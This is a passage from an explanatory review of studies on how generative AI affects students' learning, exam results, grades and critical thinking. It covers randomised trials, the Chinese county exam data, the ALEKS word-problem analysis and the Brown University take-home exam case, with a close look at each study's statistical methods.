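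Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from AI with guidance, and they pasted questions into it the least. The effects were weaker, and sometimes negative, for men and for students with low grades. These differences need to be confirmed in other studies, because the students chose whether to paste and because splitting a sample by sex and grades makes chance findings more likely. If they are confirmed, AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students without changing the average.

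A study can also find no effect because it was too small to detect one. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes a semester-long experiment with 57 students, in which exam results and final grades were very close in the classes with and without AI. An experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 SD or more, which is larger than any loss in the trials above. The result therefore rules out only a very large loss in that course.

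### Telling students how to use it

If the harm comes from delegating work to AI, colleges might do better to guide students' use of AI than to ban it. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested this idea in a required econometrics course with about 300 students at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built an assistant in ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials, including old exams and their solutions, and ran two trials in the same semester.

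Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. Their midterm scores were no better. This tells us little about whether the assistant worked, because the messages raised the share of students using it by only 11 percentage points. Even if using it had raised a student's score by 0.5 SD, the average difference between the groups would have been:

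0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 SD

A trial of this size couldn't have detected that.

Before the final exam, a new random half of the students received three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails contained instructions to ask for step-by-step reasoning and check the answers, along with prompts for generating practice questions. These students scored 0.21 SD higher on the final and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. Their scores improved on open questions that required structured reasoning, but there was no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

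Of all the results from real courses, this comes closest to an improvement in thinking. But the emails raised the share of students who said they used the assistant like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from those students, each of them would have had to improve by about 2 SD, which is implausible. The emails presumably also helped in other ways, perhaps by getting students to practise on questions like those in past exams or by reminding them to study. The comparison group received no emails at that point, so a reminder alone could have contributed to the gain. The estimate may also be too high by chance, because the groups had only 140 and 149 students.

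Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including Gallegos's and Bastani's, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards better use of the same AI tool.

| How researchers guided the learners | Later test scores, compared with unguided use |
|---|---|
| Structured sequence of prompts (construction engineering) | 0.78 SD higher |
| Emails with advice and prompts (econometrics) | 0.21 SD higher |
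| Tutor that gave hints instead of answers (school maths) | 0.18 SD higher |
| Compulsory note-taking (reading in secondary schools) | 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher |
| Tutor with built-in learning support | No clear difference |
| Brief written advice (Esperanto) | No clear difference |

Guided students did better than unguided students in four of the six, which is decent evidence that how students use AI matters. However, guided students can do better than unguided ones without doing better than students who have no AI. In the Turkish trial, the guidance only prevented a loss. A college deciding whether to bring AI into a course also needs the comparison with no AI.

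### Studies of critical thinking itself

Zahra and colleagues used a standard test of critical thinking, which none of the course trials above did. In a statistics course for 14 undergraduates in spring 2025, they set out to make ChatGPT a "thinking partner". Students first thought about a problem on their own, then discussed it with ChatGPT, and finally reported what had changed in their thinking. The instructors prompted ChatGPT to ask Socratic questions. Students handed in their chat logs, and part of each assignment's mark depended on how well they had used ChatGPT, regardless of the quality of its output.

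The students took the Watson-Glaser test at the start and end of the semester. The table gives their average percentile ranks.

| Part of the test | Start | End | Chance of a change this large if nothing had really changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | 44 | 37 | 20% |
| Evaluating arguments | 36 | 36 | 99% |
| Recognising assumptions | 33 | 37 | 45% |

Zahra and colleagues conclude that a semester of such teaching can improve students' learning of the subject but doesn't change standardised critical thinking scores. Both conclusions are too strong. They measured statistical learning with a questionnaire about how confident students felt, and most people feel more confident about statistics after taking a course in it. An ordinary semester of college would add only about 0.07 SD to critical thinking scores on Huber and Kuncel's figures, which is too little to detect in 14 people.

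The pilot also had no control group, so it could not show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the scores. Even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because the students also practised thinking before asking for help and explaining how their minds had changed, and both exercises could improve reasoning without AI. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, a second class would have to do the same exercises with a classmate or a textbook in place of ChatGPT.

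In the chat logs, 37% of the students' 442 messages described the assignment and 22% asked for general improvements. Only 12% showed what the researchers classed as higher-order thinking, and these proportions hardly changed over the semester. The students mostly used ChatGPT to check and polish their work, even though they had a Socratic prompt, could earn marks for using it well, and had an instructor who kept telling them that their own thinking mattered more than the model's output.

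In another study, *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee chemistry teachers prepared for class with either generative AI or readings. The study found that AI had only a marginal effect on their "critical thinking awareness". The AI group had a better attitude to learning, but the readings group designed better lessons. The marks for the lesson plans may be the more useful result, because designing a lesson takes a good deal of judgement, while a student's awareness of critical thinking could rise without any change in their thinking.

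In the counterargument study, AI supplies an argument and students write the case against it. This makes it harder for students to hand the criticism over to AI, at least if they write under supervision. Some faculty in the January 2026 survey were already setting similar assignments.

### Averages across studies

Combining studies should help when each one is small. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 experiments other than their own and found a gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% margin of 0.08 to 0.29 SD. The figure mostly reflects tests, taken without AI, of material the students had just studied. It is evidence against the idea that AI generally stops students from learning, but it can't confirm or refute a forecast about critical thinking.

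Meta-analyses can also look for the conditions under which AI helps most. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no statistically significant differences by discipline, type of test, length of study, type of task or version of the model. These factors may still matter, because dividing up a set of studies leaves few in each category. Comparing short studies with somewhat longer ones also gives little evidence about AI's effects over four years of college.

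Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and omit dull ones, can inflate any such average. Suppose that AI tutoring really adds 0.2 SD, and that many researchers test it with 30 students in each group. A trial that small reaches statistical significance only if the measured gain is about 0.5 SD or more. If only the trials with significant gains were published, their average gain would be about 0.6 SD, three times the true gain. Published losses would be exaggerated in the same way if journals preferred alarming results. Large trials such as the Turkish one therefore deserve more weight than many small ones.

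### Following students for a year or more

None of these trials lasted longer than a semester, and the only one with a standard test of critical thinking had 14 students. Longer studies are difficult because researchers can't keep hundreds of students away from ChatGPT for a year. The university's rules didn't even allow Gallegos to keep the comparison group away from the course assistant.

Researchers could more easily vary how colleges teach. They could randomly choose some first-year courses to have students write essays in class and others to train them to use AI for questions and feedback, then give all the students a supervised critical thinking test at the start and end of the year. If one way of teaching eliminated the normal yearly gain of 0.15 SD, researchers would need about 700 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large university has that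 many students, but getting them to try hard on a test that doesn't count may be harder.

Colleges that gave the CLA+ before 2022 could also repeat it with their current students and compare their gains with those of the earlier students. That would be much cheaper, but other things besides AI changed in those years. For example, most students who graduated in 2026 had spent part of high school learning from home during the pandemic.

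## Exam results before and after students took up AI

School and university records cover years of work by students who use AI however they like, whereas the trials lasted a semester at most. But these students choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

For *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for 30 months, across nine subjects. About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen by 30%, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

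### Comparing changes instead of scores

Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that some students start using AI in January, and that their average exam score is 70 in December and 58 in June. The 12-point fall might be due to AI, or the June exam might have been harder. Over the same months, the average among students who don't use AI falls from 68 to 65. The method subtracts the second change from the first:

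effect of AI = (58 − 70) − (65 − 68) = −12 − (−3) = −9 points

The two groups don't need to start at the same level, and in this example the AI users began 2 points ahead. But the comparison assumes that without AI, their scores would have fallen by the same 3 points as everyone else's, to 67. Nobody can check this parallel trends assumption directly, because nobody can see how the AI users would have done in June without AI. If their scores would have fallen by 8 points anyway, the true effect of AI would be −4 points, not −9.

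Researchers can at least check whether the two groups' exam scores moved together before anyone started using AI. In the Chinese data they did, and their averages differed by only about 0.2%.

The Chinese students started using AI in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues made a separate comparison for each starting month and averaged the results. They compared AI users with students who hadn't used it by June 2025. Adding students who had yet to start in a given month to the comparison group made practically no difference.

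### The Chinese results

The local education bureau surveyed the students in late June 2025 about when they had first used generative AI. Teachers sent out the survey and told students to look up the registration dates in their apps. About 80% of students had used AI by the time of the survey, compared with almost none in 2022. The bureau also supplied exam results and homework records from a digital platform, which logged when each student opened and submitted an assignment.

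| Outcome | Change after taking up AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, after 6 to 10 months | 18% higher |
| Time per assignment, after 6 to 10 months | 19 minutes less, from 64 to about 45 |
| Monthly exams, after 6 to 10 months | 20% lower |
| Entrance exams, all AI users | 7% lower |
| High school entrance exam, after two years or more | 24% lower |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | 18% lower |

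The 18% and 24% losses on entrance exams apply only to the few students who had used AI for at least two years. Strömberg and colleagues think the losses built up slowly because these exams cover several years of material, and most users had learned some of it before they had AI. The evidence is also weaker than for the monthly exams, because students sit each entrance exam only once and the researchers had to use ordinary exam scores as the "before" measurement.

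On the monthly exams, students lost an average of 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The best third of students lost more than the weakest third (24% against 16%).

Strömberg and colleagues also checked whether teachers or classmates could have distorted the results. Teachers might have changed their exams as more students used AI, but the loss was 23% on county-wide exams, which were the same at every school. Non-users might have studied less because their classmates had more free time, but their scores were not significantly lower in classes with more AI users.

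### Homework done too fast

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students typed into a chatbot, so they inferred who was outsourcing homework from how quickly students finished it. Students without AI generally took at least 50 minutes per assignment, so the researchers classified AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing all of it.

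By this measure, 58% of AI users outsourced homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% did, and 50% outsourced all of it. These students got high marks for homework, about what a chatbot would get on similar questions, but very low marks in exams.

Students who used AI but kept up their homework time had only small losses. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and they got better homework marks. Their exam scores before they used AI were close to average, so they weren't unusually good students.

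This matches the tutor-and-delegation model's prediction, but it doesn't prove that making students spend longer on homework would protect them. The students who kept up their time may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot. Few of them were slow workers, either. After six months, no AI user averaged more than 65 minutes, while non-users averaged 64. Some may have learned slightly less just because they spent less time.

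### How large is a 20% fall?

The 20% fall is a percentage of the average score among students not using AI. If that average were 70 marks, the fall would be 14 marks.

Strömberg and colleagues convert the fall to 1.4 SD, which would take the median student down to about the 8th percentile. The figure is so large partly because they averaged each student's scores across seven to nine subjects. Good and bad subjects even out, so these averages have a smaller SD than scores in any one subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which would take the median student to about the 20th percentile.

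That is still about four times the loss in the Turkish trial. Strömberg and colleagues call their results similar to that trial's 17% fall. But the Turkish fall was only about 0.2 SD, so the two results are much closer as percentages than in standard deviations.

The loss also seems too big for the amount of homework involved. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too, and that missing this practice makes it harder to follow the next lesson. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure either.

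### Were these students already slipping?

Students may turn to AI because they are already struggling. The matching trends before adoption make a gradual decline an unlikely explanation, but a sudden shock could still both lower a student's marks and lead the student to AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents moving away for work. Demombynes praises the study as careful and rigorous, but calls the effect "extraordinarily large by the standards of education research".

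Strömberg and colleagues anticipated this objection. Only five students who weren't using AI ever had a fall of more than 20% over six months. If severe shocks were common, more of these students should have had such falls, especially in 2022 and 2023, when most students hadn't taken up AI. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the whole explanation and probably played a very minor role, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

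Self-reported starting dates could also be wrong. Strömberg and colleagues point out that marks didn't start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the losses appear more slowly. Some students may also have hidden their AI use because their own teachers sent the survey. If AI is harmful, counting these students as non-users would make the estimated loss too small.

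The earliest dates are harder to explain. The study's largest five-month losses, around 25%, were in early 2023, among students who said they had started using AI in autumn 2022. The first of them reported starting in September or October, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots among these students, in August 2023. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that the tools of September 2022 were more limited, but it's hard to see which of them could have done a Chinese teenager's homework. If these students had misremembered and started later, their marks shouldn't have fallen so soon.

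The same problem affects the 18% and 24% losses on entrance exams, because students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started before Doubao existed. A few may have used a VPN to get around China's ban on ChatGPT.

Some of the background data look wrong too. About three-quarters of the families supposedly had incomes below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, in a county where annual GDP per person is nearly $6,000. That may be a coding error that doesn't affect the exam scores, but outside researchers should examine the raw data before anyone relies on the study's exact figures.

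The most believable estimate is probably the 16% loss in June 2025 among students who had started five months earlier. Capable Chinese chatbots were easy to get by then, and students had to remember only as far back as January. The finding that students who hand over their homework do worse in exams is more believable than the size of the loss, because the Turkish trial, which assigned students at random, also found a loss.

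### From Chinese schools to American colleges

Students in grades 10 to 12 lost 17% on monthly exams, compared with 24% in grades 7 to 9, so American college students might lose even less. But teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI, so age itself may not have protected them. The Chinese students spent about 35 hours a week in class and 7 to 9 on their main homework. College students usually do much more of their work unsupervised, so they have more chances to have AI do it.

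The monthly exams often resembled the homework, so students who skipped the homework missed direct preparation for them. In many college courses, the exam is less like the assignments.

A fall in exam scores also isn't the same as a fall in critical thinking. The entrance exams come closer to testing reasoning than the monthly ones, because a question may require students to combine several topics and choose the method themselves. But even these exams don't separate reasoning from knowledge of the subject.

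### Word problems and graph problems in the US

The closest American evidence comes from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

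Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a placement test on the same platform, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones.

A 25% fall in the odds is not a 25-point fall in scores. According to FutureEd, an American education think tank, students taking the supervised test after ChatGPT's release got about 60% of the word problems right. The earlier figure must then have been about 67%:

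odds before = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ 0.75 = 2, or two right answers for every wrong one

The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is also imprecise. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be between 2% and 44%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation they can think of fits the whole pattern. The rise in scores on unsupervised tests looks like cheating with AI, but the fall on supervised ones could have a separate cause. If students had become worse at reading, for example, they would do worse on word problems and about the same on graphs. The researchers didn't observe AI use, and their data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

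Students usually take this test before their first college mathematics course, so the results probably reflect high school more than college. Word problems require some reasoning, such as deciding what to calculate, but students can solve them without weighing evidence or questioning a source.

### Higher grades where homework counts more

College grades have gone up since ChatGPT was released, at least in courses where it can do the work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large research university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses from August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to work out how much of each course's required work was writing or coding, then compared grade changes in courses with more and less of this work.

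The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, but this figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with one that has none. In the average course, these tasks made up 24% of the work, so the implied rise is much smaller:

0.24 × 13 ≈ 3 percentage points

If better learning had raised grades, they should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams. In courses where homework counted for less of the grade, Chirikov found only a small rise linked to writing and coding, and that rise could have been due to chance. Where homework counted for more, the rise was 16 points larger. Grades didn't rise in courses with more oral presentations, which a chatbot can't give on a student's behalf.

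In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd found a similar pattern at an Israeli university. Grades rose in courses where AI could do the work, especially for weaker students, which narrowed the grade gap between strong and weak students.

Both studies suggest that grades have become a worse guide to what students can do alone, but neither shows that students can do less than before. A student who would have earned a B in 2021 may now get an A with the same knowledge.

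### Take-home and supervised exams

A change of exam format can show a gap between what students hand in and what they can do alone. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 grades over five years from a compulsory Norwegian course on organisational theory and leadership. The course had a take-home exam from 2021 to 2024 and a supervised, closed-book exam in 2025. In 2025, failures rose sharply and middle grades became rarer, while the share of top grades hardly changed.

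AI may not be the main reason. Students in 2025 couldn't use books, notes or chatbots, and had to write under supervision. The grades from 2021 to 2024 were also broadly similar, although ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. If AI had been helping weak students pass, failures should have become rarer as it spread. Students may have learned less each year while AI made up the difference, but the change in format is a simpler explanation.

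The best-known case is an advanced economics course at Brown University. After a shooting on campus in December 2025, Roberto Serrano gave his students a take-home midterm, with no aids allowed, to spare them the stress of a classroom exam. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 and that 40 got full marks. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual.

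Serrano held the final exam in person. By then 18 students had dropped the course, and another nine didn't turn up. The remaining 59 averaged 48.6, and 19 of them failed. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) reports that the average on the final had never been below 65 before. The Decoder noted that three students went from 100 on the midterm to zero on the final.

This is strong evidence of cheating, and the wording of the answers is better evidence than the averages. When Serrano's graders put the questions into ChatGPT, it produced a needlessly convoluted proof, and the same reasoning appeared in dozens of students' exams. Most of the faculty in the January 2026 survey thought cheating had increased on their campuses, but few are likely to have had evidence this clear.

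The case is much weaker evidence that AI made these students worse at economics, let alone at critical thinking. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reported that enrolment was about three times the usual number, perhaps because Serrano had announced take-home exams. The course may therefore have attracted students who would have done badly on a supervised exam in any year. Many in the class were also studying in the aftermath of a shooting that had killed two students.

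Unsupervised exams had problems before ChatGPT. Another instructor recalls in *No! You're saying students cheat?* that exam scores were noticeably higher during the pandemic. Measuring what AI added at Brown would require supervised results from similar students who had taken the course without AI.

Serrano's course alone cannot show how often such a drop happens elsewhere. Journalists covered it because the drop was so dramatic, and they have little reason to write about courses in which supervised marks stayed the same, such as the one in the semester-long experiment with 57 students.
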